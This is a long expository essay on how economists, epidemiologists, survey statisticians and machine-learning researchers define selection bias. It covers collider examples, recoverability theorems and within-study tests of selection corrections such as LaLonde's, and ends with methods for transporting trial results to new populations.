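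In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) pointed out this inconsistency and proposed definitions based on causal graphs. Confounding arises when the treatment and the outcome share a common cause. Selection bias arises when an analyst conditions on a common effect of two variables, where one is the treatment or a cause of it and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases with a particular value of it, or adjusting for it.

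According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, descriptive epidemiologists traditionally used "selection bias" to mean errors in choosing a representative sample, and survey statisticians generally still do. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) apply the term to any preferential exclusion of cases from the data, and they represent this exclusion with arrows into the selection variable S.

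| Researchers | Usual meaning of "selection bias" | In the lending example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Unrecorded causes of the outcome affect who enters the data or who gets a treatment | The officer's impression affects approval; staff remind borrowers who worry them | Heckman; Björk and colleagues |
| Epidemiologists | Conditioning on a common effect | Reminders and money troubles both make borrowers close their accounts, and the lender studies only open accounts | Hernán and colleagues |
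| Survey statisticians | An unrepresentative sample | Three quarters of approved applicants are salaried, compared with half of all applicants | *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, on descriptive epidemiology |
| Researchers who use causal graphs | Treatment, outcome or their causes affect who enters the data | Employment and the officer's impression affect approval | Bareinboim and colleagues |
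| Machine-learning researchers | Often covariate shift alone | Case A only | Liu and colleagues |

Usage also varies within each field. Kimura and Hino list sample selection bias separately from covariate shift, but Zadrozny's theorem, which they give for sample selection bias, assumes that selection does not depend on y given x.

Shifts are named for the part of the distribution that differs, whatever the cause. In target shift, also called label shift, P(y) differs between source and target while P(x|y) does not. Liu and colleagues treat target shift as a separate category from selection bias, but selection alone can produce it, for example when a researcher collects the files of every borrower who defaulted and only a random tenth of those who repaid.

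### Two coins

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and reports the result only if at least one is heads. The reports then consist of heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads in equal proportions. The second coin is heads in half of the reports where the first is heads, and in all of the reports where the first is tails. The tosses are independent, but they are associated in the reports because both affect whether the result is reported, which makes reporting a collider.

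In 1946 Joseph Berkson pointed out that two unrelated diseases can be associated among hospital patients if each makes admission more likely. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example and call this Berkson's paradox.

The same thing can happen in a randomized trial. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a study of HIV drugs in which side effects and severe illness both make patients drop out. Suppose the drug has no effect on the risk of AIDS, which is 40% for severely ill patients and 10% for the rest. Researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to the drug and 1,000 to no drug, and half of each group is severely ill.

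| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill patients who stay | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Severely ill patients who stay | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| AIDS cases among those who stay | 80 | 165 |
| Apparent risk | 16% | 22% |

The true risk is 25% in both groups, but the drug appears to lower it because the patients who put up with side effects and stayed were less often severely ill. Random assignment does not prevent this, because patients drop out after it. If the researchers recorded severity, they could recover the 25% by weighting the remaining patients by the inverse of their chance of staying.

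A collider does not always produce this kind of bias. If side effects had caused the same share of mildly ill and severely ill patients to leave, out of those who would otherwise have stayed, the two groups would have remained comparable.

### Selection caused by x, by y or by both

Bareinboim and colleagues call P(y|x) for the whole population recoverable if the causal graph and the selected data are enough to identify it. In the simplest graphs, x affects y, and one or both of them affect selection into the sample (S).

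| Arrows into S | Example | Are outcome rates for each x recoverable? | Is the odds ratio recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x | A lender approves by employment alone | Yes | Yes |
| From y | A researcher collects more files on defaulters | No | Yes |
| From both | The researcher collects more files on defaulters, especially self-employed ones | No | Not in general |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. Suppose 10% of borrowers who get reminders default, and 20% of those who don't. Their odds of default are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A researcher who collects every defaulter's file and a tenth of the other borrowers' files would find default rates of 53% and 71%. But this sampling multiplies both odds by ten, so their ratio is still 2.25. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which deliberately include a larger share of people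 with a disease than of people without it.

The general theorem is that P(y|x) is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if X separates S from Y in the graph, meaning that conditioning on X blocks every path between S and Y. P(y|x) then equals P(y|x, S=1), which the analyst can estimate from the selected data.

The harder part of the proof shows that no method works for any other graph. As an example in which y causes selection, suppose half of all applicants would repay, and a researcher has files on 60% of those who would and 20% of those who would not. Repayers make up 75% of the files. The researcher would get the same files if 75% of all applicants would repay and selection were random. The graph allows both possibilities, and the researcher cannot tell them apart by collecting more files in the same way.

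Case B fails the test because whatever gives the officer a good impression also affects repayment. Data from outside the selected sample can help. If x and some further variables c together separate S from Y, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c, S=1) · P(c|x)

where the first factor comes from the selected data and the second from data on the whole population. When the officer wrote down the impression for every applicant, this formula gave the correct 40% repayment rate for the self-employed.

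Missing records can bias a result in ways that are hard to spot without drawing the graph. Suppose some regional offices send more reminders and also keep better records, while staff everywhere send extra reminders to borrowers they worry about. Even if region has no effect on repayment, the missing records cause bias because the reminder is a collider between region and staff worry. In regions that send few reminders, the borrowers who get one are mostly those staff worry about. Those regions are underrepresented in the records, so reminded borrowers will appear to repay more often than they do.

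Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, stress that confounding and selection bias can each occur without the other. For graphs in which every common cause is recorded, they prove that selected data alone determine P(y|do(x)) exactly when selection is unaffected by both the outcome and every variable that affects the outcome other than through the treatment. A trial whose volunteers are younger than the population fails this test if age affects recovery, because the trial data do not show the population's age distribution. The same trial could be free of selection bias under Hernán and colleagues' definition.

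### Differences made by sampling and differences found in nature

Pearl and Bareinboim use "sampling selection bias" for the problem of generalizing between samples drawn from one population by different criteria. They limit transportability to "nature-induced, not man-made disparities". A lender that generalizes from approved applicants to all applicants faces sampling selection bias, because its own decisions removed people from the data. Data on the rejected applicants would fix this. Generalizing to another country where borrowers repay differently is a transportability problem, and more data on domestic borrowers would not solve it.

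The labels are somewhat misleading. Björk and colleagues point out that much selection happens without any study. For example, smoking raises the risk of rheumatoid arthritis, but researchers have found that among patients, smokers' joints deteriorate no faster than nonsmokers', or even more slowly. Nicotine may reduce inflammation, or patients who never smoked may have become ill for other reasons that also make the disease progress faster. In the second case, having arthritis is a collider, even though no researcher decided who would get it. Conversely, Pearl and Bareinboim's theory would count automatic payment systems as a natural difference, even though banks and governments create them. It seems better to ask whether the data leave out members of the target population or whether the target population works differently.

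### A wrong correction and a false dispute

*Endogeneity versus sample selection bias*, a help page for the statistical software Stata, answers a question from a user who wanted to estimate how union membership affects wages. The user had data on members and nonmembers, planned to control for "sample selection bias" using each worker's predicted probability of membership, and was trying to relate this to Heckman's two-step method. But membership was a treatment, and the sample included both groups. The page distinguishes selection into a sample from selection into a treatment, which can occur separately or together.

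Confusing them can lead to the wrong correction. Under Heckman's assumptions, unrecorded traits change the average log wage by

σ · φ/Φ for members, and −σ · φ/(1 − Φ) for nonmembers

where Φ is now the probability of joining. If that probability is 50% and σ is 0.1, members earn about 0.08 more than their recorded traits and membership would imply, and nonmembers earn 0.08 less. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of membership by 0.16 log points. An analyst who applied the sample-selection formula to everyone would subtract 0.08 from both groups and leave the entire error in place. Fitting the equation to members alone, as if the other wages were missing, would not help either, because an effect of membership cannot be estimated from members only.

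This confusion matters because Heckman's method is widely used. Certo, Busenbark and colleagues (2016), in *Sample selection bias and Heckman models in strategic management research*, report that strategy researchers' use of it grew by more than 700% in a decade, with significant inconsistencies in how they applied and interpreted it. They distinguish sample selection bias from ordinary omitted-variable bias and warn that researchers need to know which is present to correct it effectively. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, warn strategy researchers against relying on Heckman's two-step method without a valid instrument.

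In other cases the choice of word makes no difference to the analysis. Hernán and colleagues imagine a study, restricted to firefighters, of whether physical activity prevents heart disease. People who enjoy exercise and people from certain social backgrounds are more likely to become firefighters, and background also affects heart disease through childhood diet. Many epidemiologists would call background a confounder because the researchers have to adjust for it. Under the structural definition, the problem is selection bias from studying only firefighters, not confounding. Either way, researchers would make the same adjustment and get the same estimate. The causal structure still matters for planning, since a study of the general population would not need to record background to avoid this bias.

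Epidemiologists have recently had a similar argument about whether to call all collider bias selection bias. Hernán and colleagues had applied the term even when an analyst adjusts for a collider without dropping anyone. Lu, Gonsalves and Westreich (2023) question this usage in *Selection bias requires selection*. The adjustment can bias the estimate whatever the bias is called, so the disagreement is about terminology.

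### Disagreements that survive translation

Researchers who agree on terms must still decide which population an estimate should describe. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, build on a distinction between type 1 selection bias, which is a failure of internal validity, and type 2, which is a failure of external validity. The lender's reminder experiment had only type 2 bias, of 2 percentage points, and involved no collider. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* nevertheless counts differences of this kind as selection bias, and *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* uses the term for any analysis sample that does not represent the target population. The 2 points matter only to a lender that plans to approve other applicants, whatever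 the difference is called.

The choice is harder when the treatment affects who is selected. In *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature*, Lu, Howe and colleagues (2025) say researchers have neglected this case. Mathur and Shpitser imagine a company that offers flexible hours to reduce sick days. The offer may also persuade people with chronic illnesses to stay.

Suppose 100 people have worked for the company. The 50 healthy ones stay with or without flexible hours and take 4 sick days a year. The 50 with chronic illnesses would take 12 sick days a year without flexible hours and 10 with them. Only 10 of these 50 stay if the company doesn't offer flexible hours, but 40 stay if it does.

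| Comparison | Change in average sick days |
|---|---|
| All 100 people, if all of them were employed | −1.0 |
| The 60 people who would stay without the offer | −0.3 |
| The workforce with the offer and the workforce without it | +1.3 |

All three figures are correct. The last compares 90 employees with 60, so it is not a causal effect on any fixed group of people, but it may be the one the company needs to plan staff cover. A doctor would probably care more about the first.

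Researchers also disagree about what to assume when selection may depend on something unrecorded. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem implies that nobody can recover the repayment rate in case B from the approved loans without adding assumptions to the graph. Heckman's method produces an estimate because it also assumes linearity and normality. Bareinboim and colleagues avoid such assumptions, and they avoid relying on selection probabilities, which are often unknown. But in case B their approach shows only that the approved loans are not enough to recover the rate.

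A machine-learning researcher who assumes covariate shift also assumes that loan officers have no unrecorded impressions that help predict repayment. An economist who expects officers to have such impressions disagrees with the researcher about how officers work. Even if they agreed on every definition, they would need repayment data from the kinds of applicants officers reject to find out who is right.

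## Testing selection corrections against randomized experiments

Some job training programmes have admitted applicants by lottery, which lets economists test selection corrections against a randomized experiment. The applicants who lost the lottery form a control group, and their earnings show what the trainees would have earned without training. An analyst can replace this control group with people from a general survey, correct for the differences between them and the trainees, and compare the resulting estimate of the training's effect with the trial's. Methodologists call this a within-study comparison.

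The survey respondents are then the source population, the trainees are the target population, and the control group serves the same purpose as the loans that the lender granted at random.

### The National Supported Work programme

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration in the US offered people with very poor job prospects 9 to 18 months of subsidized work in small crews. Its managers selected participants at random from qualified applicants. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, asked what an econometrician would have concluded without the control group. According to the trial, the programme raised annual earnings by $851 for women, who were long-term welfare recipients, and by $886 for men, who were former drug addicts, former offenders or high-school dropouts.

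LaLonde took his comparison groups from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). The people in them were much better off than the trainees. In 1975, before the training, the male trainees earned about $3,100 on average, compared with about $19,100 for the men from the PSID.

| Estimated effect on annual earnings (1982 dollars) | Men, PSID | Men, CPS | Women, PSID | Women, CPS |
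|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 886 | 886 | 851 | 851 |
| No adjustment | −15,578 | −8,870 | −3,357 | −3,363 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | −8,067 | −4,416 | −2,143 | −2,650 |
| Difference in earnings growth | 425 | 1,714 | 3,097 | 3,578 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables, including earlier earnings | −1,228 | −805 | 2,097 | 1,041 |
| Heckman's two-step method | −1,333 to −667 | −22 to 213 | 1,129 to 1,747 | 439 to 1,102 |

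The ranges in the last row come from different choices of excluded variables. Heckman's method usually came closer to the trial's estimates than regression, and LaLonde concluded that it did no worse than the simpler methods and perhaps better. For men, the selection term was always statistically significant, and its sign implied that men with unrecorded disadvantages were more likely to be in training, as Heckman's approach would predict. But the men's estimates varied by $1,546, and the excluded variables included marital status and living in a city, which probably affect earnings directly.

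LaLonde also asked whether an econometrician could have picked out the good estimates without the trial's results. Training cannot affect earlier earnings, so a method that finds an "effect" on 1975 earnings has not made the groups comparable. This check, now called a placebo test, ruled out many of the worst estimates but passed some bad ones. One comparison group was 118 women from the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working when interviewed in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within $100 of the trainees', and every method gave an effect of about $3,000, roughly 3.5 times the trial's figure. An analyst without the trial's control group would have had little reason to doubt that estimate.

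The trial's own estimates are imprecise, which limits any such test. The standard error for men was $476, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820. An estimate of −$8,067 is plainly wrong, but the trial provides little evidence against an estimate of $213, which lies inside the interval.

### Matching in the same data

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion from LaLonde's data on men. They grouped or matched people by propensity score and discarded survey members who did not resemble any trainee. They also used only men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 62% of LaLonde's male trainees and raised the trial's estimate to $1,794. Their propensity-score estimates were close to that figure, which seemed to strongly support assuming selection on observables.

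However, Dehejia and Wahba had changed the sample and the recorded variables as well as the method. Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does matching overcome LaLonde's critique of nonexperimental estimators?*, found that the matching estimates were highly sensitive to the sample and to the variables in the propensity score. The estimator that did best in their tests matched people and then compared changes in their earnings, to remove unrecorded differences that stay constant over time. In a 2003 version of the paper, they called matching potentially useful but not "a general solution to the evaluation problem".

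Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that each pairing of trainees with a comparison group needs its own specification of the propensity score. This is a reasonable defence of the technique, but it is less help to an analyst who finds several acceptable specifications that give different answers and has no trial to help choose between them.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data using modern estimators, including several that use machine learning. They first trimmed the samples, dropping people without close counterparts in the other group. In Dehejia and Wahba's sample with the CPS as comparison, the trimmed estimates agreed well with each other and centred on $1,911, the trial's estimate for the same trainees. With the PSID, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. After trimming,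 they were all negative, compared with $306 in the trial, but they were too imprecise for the difference to be significant. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates were also negative.

Imbens and Xu therefore consider the successful combination of sample and survey an outlier. Even there, the average effect agreed with the trial's partly by luck, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled. The researchers' estimates for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial's data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the untrimmed CPS as the comparison. Trimming reduced these errors but did not remove them.

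Trimming also changes the target population. The trial's estimate fell from $1,794 to $306 in the PSID comparison because Imbens and Xu had removed trainees as well as survey members. Some of that drop may be due to chance, but an estimate for the trainees who resemble people in the PSID may not apply to the other trainees.

Every estimator failed a placebo test on 1975 earnings, even after trimming. Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment for this test, and the main comparison may be valid only because it adjusts for them. The failure therefore raises doubt about the main estimates but doesn't prove that they are biased. A study of lottery winners' earnings, which had records of six earlier years, passed a similar test easily. The results suggest that once the groups overlap, the choice of estimator matters much less than whether the recorded variables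 explain selection.

### Dividing the bias into parts

LaLonde's comparisons could have failed because the survey members lived in different places from the trial participants, or because they answered different questions. Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues (1998), in *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, had better data from a trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act. They compared men in the trial's control group with men who were eligible for the programme but did not take part. Both groups lived in the same labour markets and answered the same questionnaire. Neither received the training, so any difference in their earnings is bias.

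They first estimated each man's propensity score, p. Write a(p) for the average earnings of controls with a given p, and n(p) for those of nonparticipants. Let f(p) and g(p) be the shares of the two groups with that p. Where the groups overlap, the gap in earnings splits into two sums:

Σ a(p)·f(p) − Σ n(p)·g(p) = Σ n(p)·[f(p) − g(p)] + Σ [a(p) − n(p)]·f(p)

The first sum on the right arises because the groups contain different proportions of men at each value of p. The second is the difference that remains between men with the same p. Men outside the overlap contribute a third part. Lecture slides on the article by Heckman, Smith and colleagues (2023) give the size of each part, averaged over 18 months, for 508 controls and 388 nonparticipants.

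| Source of the gap | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Men with no counterpart in the other group | +218 |
| Different proportions of each kind of man | −584 |
| Differences between men with the same p | +23 |
| Total (rounded) | −342 |

The first two figures are best read together because about two fifths of the controls fell outside the overlap. Those controls' earnings count in the first row but not the second, which pushes the two figures in opposite directions. The two figures sum to −366, slightly more than the whole gap.

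This favours the statisticians' emphasis on comparing similar people, because selection on unobservables accounts for little of the raw gap. But it also supports Heckman's concern, because a correction that removes nearly all of the original bias can still leave an error almost as large as the effect. Among controls who had counterparts, the remaining bias averaged $38 a month, or 87% of the training's estimated effect of $44.

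The $38 has a standard error of $63, so it does not by itself show that any bias remained. Biases of opposite sign at different values of p can also cancel in an average. Heckman and colleagues ran fuller tests and rejected the assumptions behind matching. The tests supported a selection model in which the bias depends only on p, and a version of matching that compares changes in earnings.

Heckman's original correction, which uses the inverse Mills ratio, had an average error of −$521 a month when applied to everyone. This was worse than making no correction. When Heckman and colleagues restricted it to the range where participants and nonparticipants overlapped and reweighted the nonparticipants, the error fell to −$36, about as small as the $47 from one form of matching. Much of the original error evidently came from using an assumed curve to compare men who had little in common.

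Location also affected the error. When they compared controls in Jersey City and Providence with nonparticipants in Corpus Christi and Fort Wayne, the same form of matching had an error of −$216, about five times the training effect. LaLonde's use of national surveys therefore probably explains part of his results.

Differences between questionnaires can cause similar errors. Diaz and Handa (2006), who extended these tests to Mexico, used a comparison survey with more detailed questions about food spending than the programme's own survey. Even identical families would probably have reported more food spending in the comparison survey, which would make a programme that raised food spending look less effective.

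### Randomizing the method of assignment

Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, removed these other differences by design. They randomly divided 445 psychology students into two groups. They randomly assigned each student in one group to about 15 minutes of training in mathematics or vocabulary. Students in the other group chose their training, and 62% chose vocabulary. Both groups attended the same sessions and took the same tests, so apart from chance differences, they differed only in the method of assignment.

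| Estimated benefit of training (test points) | Mathematics | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Free choice, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Free choice, regression on a wide range of variables | 3.85 | 8.21 |
| Free choice, propensity score from sex, age, marital status and ethnicity | 4.84 | 8.77 |

Regression removed 84% of the bias in mathematics and 94% in vocabulary. The researchers recorded 25 variables, including test scores and whether each student preferred literature to mathematics, which was the best single predictor of the choice. Propensity scores based on all 25 variables worked about as well as regression. Propensity scores based only on the four basic traits removed 17% and 30% of the bias, respectively.

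The adjustment left the groups well balanced on the basic traits but not on many others, so the usual checks would not have revealed that it was weak.

This is the best evidence here for relying on recorded variables, if researchers find out why people choose as they do. But the test was easy. The original bias was only 25% of the effect in mathematics and 9% in vocabulary, and the evidence that it differed from zero was borderline. Students can also readily report that they dislike mathematics, whereas people who join a training programme may have reasons that no questionnaire covers. In a published comment, Roderick Little, Qi Long and Xihong Lin said the study was too small to show which adjustment is best.

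### A more decisive test

The obvious next step is to repeat the students' experiment in real programmes, using samples large enough to measure errors smaller than the programme's effect. Analysts should also commit to their estimates before they see the trial's result. LaLonde's successors knew the experimental result when they chose their samples and specifications, and even honest analysts may stop searching once their estimate is close to it. Agreement about statistical significance would be a poor measure of success, because two identical trials that each have an 80% chance of detecting an effect will agree only 68% of the time.

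Such experiments are hard to run. Shadish, Clark and Steiner describe a trial of health education for women with heart disease in which nearly two thirds refused to be randomly assigned to a group with or without a choice of treatment. They also expect funders of a randomized trial to be reluctant to pay for a nonrandomized one alongside it.

Even if corrections are right on average, they can be wrong in a particular study. Shadish, Clark and Steiner cite a 1993 summary of dozens of meta-analyses in which randomized and nonrandomized studies agreed on average but usually differed within any one meta-analysis. A lender or a ministry normally has a single study, so it needs to know whether checks that require no trial, such as placebo tests and measures of overlap, can detect a failed correction. LaLonde's comparison with the 118 women shows that they sometimes can't, and only a large collection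 of these experiments could show how often.

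## Predicting results in new places from measured differences

Importance weighting and the simplest transport formula can extend a trial's result to a new place only if people with the same recorded traits respond the same way in both places. Where researchers have run similar trials in several places, they can check this assumption by predicting the result in one place from the results in the others.

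### Three estimators

Suppose a lender has tested payment reminders on 1,000 borrowers in one city, 750 of them salaried and 250 self-employed. It also has the application forms of 1,000 borrowers in a second city, half salaried and half self-employed, where nobody has tried reminders. As before, reminders raise repayment by 2 points among salaried people and 10 among the self-employed. The average effect in the trial is therefore 4 points, while in the second city it would be 6.

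One method pools the two groups, with S = 1 for people in the trial and S = 0 for people in the second city, and gives each trial participant the weight

w(x) = P(S=0|x) / P(S=1|x)

This weight is the odds that a person with traits x comes from the target rather than the trial, or the inverse of the odds of trial participation. It is 500/750, or 2/3, for salaried people and 500/250, or 2, for the self-employed. The weighted trial contains 500 of each and gives the correct 6 points. By Bayes' rule, these weights are the earlier importance weights multiplied by a constant.

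Outcome modelling uses the trial data to predict repayment for each kind of person with a reminder, m₁(x), and without one, m₀(x). The analyst then averages the predicted effect, m₁(x) − m₀(x), over the target population. Here the average is (2 + 10)/2 = 6.

With a single trait the two methods agree. With age, race and several laboratory measurements, the analyst needs a statistical model either of who takes part or of the outcome, and either model may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator, mentioned earlier, combines the two:

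average of m₁(x) − m₀(x) in the target
+ weighted average of Y − m₁(x) among treated trial participants
− weighted average of Y − m₀(x) among untreated ones

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts that reminders add 4 points for everyone, so the first line is 4. The model overstates the effect by 2 points among salaried people and understates it by 6 among the self-employed. With the right weights, the other two lines therefore add (−2 + 6)/2 = 2, and the total is 6. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each kind of person, so the total is again 6.

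None of this helps with differences that nobody recorded. Write τ(x) for the effect among people with traits x, P(x) for how common they are in the trial, and an asterisk for the target. The gap between the two average effects is

Σ τ(x)·[P\*(x) − P(x)] + Σ [τ\*(x) − τ(x)]·P\*(x)

The estimators correct the first sum and assume the second is zero. If the second city has automatic payment, the first sum is +2 and the second is −6, so the unadjusted trial estimate is wrong by 4 points and the adjusted estimate by 6.

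The target data may also lack traits that modify the effect. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (2018) points out that researchers often know less about the target than about the trial, so they cannot adjust for some traits even though the trial recorded them.

How much an effect varies between places also depends on the scale used to measure it. The tutorial *Transporting* describes an older practice of assuming that a treatment changes risk by the same proportion everywhere. If reminders halve defaults, they prevent 10 defaults per 100 borrowers where 20% would otherwise default, but only 2 where 4% would. The effect in percentage points can therefore differ greatly between two places just because their default rates differ, and a lender can look up those rates.

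### An HIV trial

The standard example is the ACTG 320 trial, which enrolled 1,156 American adults with HIV in 1996 and 1997. It randomly assigned 577 to a three-drug combination that included a protease inhibitor and 579 to two older drugs. Over about a year, the rate of AIDS or death in the three-drug group was 0.51 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.77.

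Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, estimated what the ratio would have been among people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. They weighted the trial's participants to match that population's age, sex and race. The ratio rose to 0.57, a somewhat smaller benefit, and the interval widened to between 0.33 and 1.00.

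The adjustment covered only age, sex and race, which was narrow for such a different target population. The trial took only patients with a low CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, while recently infected people usually have higher counts. Weighting by those three variables cannot make up for the absence of patients with higher counts.

Li, Buchanan and Cole (2021), in *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs*, revisited the trial using better data on the target. They used 6,158 patients from a national cohort and, separately, 493 from a cohort of women, all of whom met the trial's main entry criteria. They adjusted for race, age, history of injecting drugs and CD4 count, and also for sex in the cohort that included men. The outcome was the change in CD4 count after four weeks.

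| Extra gain in CD4 count from the three-drug combination (95% interval) | All patients | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, unadjusted | 19 (12 to 25) | 24 (7 to 41) |
| Weighting | 18 (10 to 25) | 39 (17 to 61) |
| Outcome model | 14 (5 to 23) | 25 (−6 to 55) |
| Doubly robust | 15 (6 to 24) | In between (−3 to 60) |

For all patients combined, the choice of method hardly changes the estimate. For women, weighting raises the estimate by more than half, while outcome modelling leaves it almost unchanged. Only about a fifth of the trial's participants were women, so each method relied heavily on its model.

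Li and colleagues suggest a diagnostic for such disagreements. If the doubly robust estimate is close to the outcome model's estimate and far from the weighted one, the model of who takes part is probably wrong. The reverse pattern casts doubt on the outcome model. In a second HIV trial, which compared two drug combinations, this check suggested that the participation model was wrong. Among women, the unadjusted difference was 1, one version of weighting gave 52, and the doubly robust estimates were slightly negative. All the intervals included zero.

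The diagnostic compares two models built on the same recorded traits, so it cannot reveal a missing trait. It also relies on the treatment being the same in both places. Li and colleagues mention trials in which patients receive counseling to keep taking their drugs, which ordinary clinics may not provide.

Nobody repeated the trial in the target population, so nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. This is usually the case. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations* (2025), a review of studies that used these methods, lists money, time, infrastructure and ethics among the reasons researchers can't repeat a study in the new population.

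### Training programmes in four places

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, had results from the target location to compare with their predictions. In the mid-1980s, Arkansas, Virginia, Baltimore and San Diego each ran a randomized trial of a programme to move welfare recipients into work. The researchers treated each location in turn as the target and used data from the other locations to predict its participants' later earnings, after matching people on their traits and previous earnings.

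They separated two reasons why a prediction might fail. People in the control groups received no services from the programme in any location, so if controls with the same recorded traits earn different amounts in Baltimore and San Diego, the cause must be unrecorded traits or the local economy. If the controls' earnings match but the trainees' do not, the programmes probably differ, or people respond to them differently.

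Among controls who had worked in the previous year, adjustment removed many of the differences between locations. It worked less well for those with no recent work, who had no earnings history to match on. This agrees with the tests on LaLonde's data, in which earlier earnings were among the most useful variables.

The results for trainees are less settled. In the 1999 working paper, Hotz and colleagues reported that trainees' earnings still differed after adjustment, and suspected the four programmes had offered different services. In the published version, they could predict trainees' earnings about as well as controls', and concluded that differences between the programmes were mostly too small to matter. Four locations are evidently too few to settle the question, however many people enrolled at each.

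According to a World Bank blog post, Carlos Flores and Oscar Mitnik extended the method so that an official can draw on many locations at once. They also tried to adjust for local economic conditions and stressed how difficult this is. A trial in one city includes both young and old people, so an analyst can see whether age changes the effect. But everyone in the trial faces the same unemployment rate, so it can't show how unemployment changes the effect. Adding more people from that city doesn't help, because the analyst needs to compare cities with different unemployment rates.

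### Letters about energy use

Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) covered far more places. The company Opower posts letters to households that compare their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott collected 111 randomized trials of these letters across the United States, covering 8.6 million households. The letters and the outcome measure, metered energy use, were much the same everywhere.

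Allcott used detailed household data from the first 10 sites to predict the average effect in the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. The samples were too large for chance to explain the error. Ten successful replications would have convinced most readers that the result was general.

The early sites were unusual in ways that made the letters work better. Electricity companies in more environmentalist areas tended to adopt the programme sooner, and their customers responded more. Companies also began with the households that used the most energy, which had more to save. This is a larger version of the problem that worried Campbell and Stanley, where only one school system in ten agrees to an experiment. If places where a programme works well try it first, more trials among early adopters make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

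Energy use is easier to adjust for than environmentalism. It is on every household's record, so an analyst can adjust for it as long as the early sites included some low users. An area's environmentalism has only one value per site. An analyst could have found data on it, but ten sites, most of them probably in greener areas, would have given little idea of how much it mattered.

### How much effects vary between studies

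Trials of development programmes differ from one another in more ways than the trials of energy letters do. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Eva Vivalt assembled 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, such as cash transfers and deworming. For a typical combination of programme and outcome, predicting one study's result from the others would have given the correct sign about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

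Rachael Meager (2019) reached a milder conclusion about microcredit in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*. Seven randomized trials, in countries from Bosnia to the Philippines, had measured what happened when small loans became available, and their estimates looked quite different from each other. But estimates differ by chance even if the true effects are identical:

variance of the estimates = variance of the true effects + sampling variance

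Meager fitted a multilevel model, the kind Gelman recommended, and found that about 60% of the observed variation was sampling error. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25), the true effects would have a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Even someone who knew the average effect exactly would typically mispredict the effect in a new country by about 3.2 points.

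Differences in what the two studies covered help reconcile their findings. Meager studied one fairly uniform product whose average effect was small and possibly negligible, which leaves less room for the effect to vary. Vivalt's categories are looser, since two programmes called "cash transfers" can differ in size, conditions and the people they reach.

Both found that features of the programme account for some of the variation. In Vivalt's data, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. In Meager's data, the economic terms of the loans predicted the effects better than how researchers ran the study, although this comparison is tentative because it rests on only seven studies. Reweighting participants by age or schooling would not account for who ran the programme or the terms of the loans.

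### The same experiment at many sites

Psychologists have come closest to holding the treatment constant, in large replication projects where dozens of laboratories run the same experiments from the same instructions. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed two such projects, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For pairs of sites, it split the difference in results into the two sums given earlier, one due to a different mix of recorded traits and one that remains among people with the same traits.

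The remaining differences were large enough that confidence intervals adjusted for recorded traits contained the target site's result less often than they should have. Jin and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Benjamin Lu and others in which such traits explained less than 10% of the differences in effect between sites.

They then found that the recorded traits can be useful even when they don't explain the gap. When they measured both parts of the gap on a standard scale, the unexplained part was usually no larger than the explained part. Roughly, this means dividing each part by the standard deviation of the variation between individuals that could have produced it. Suppose the variation that recorded traits account for has a standard deviation of 1 point, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 5 points, and reweighting moves the estimate by 0.2 points. The explained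 part is then 0.2 on the standard scale. If the unexplained part is no larger on that scale, it could be as large as 0.2 × 5, or 1 point. The recorded traits would then explain little of the gap in points, but they would still give a fair idea of its possible size.

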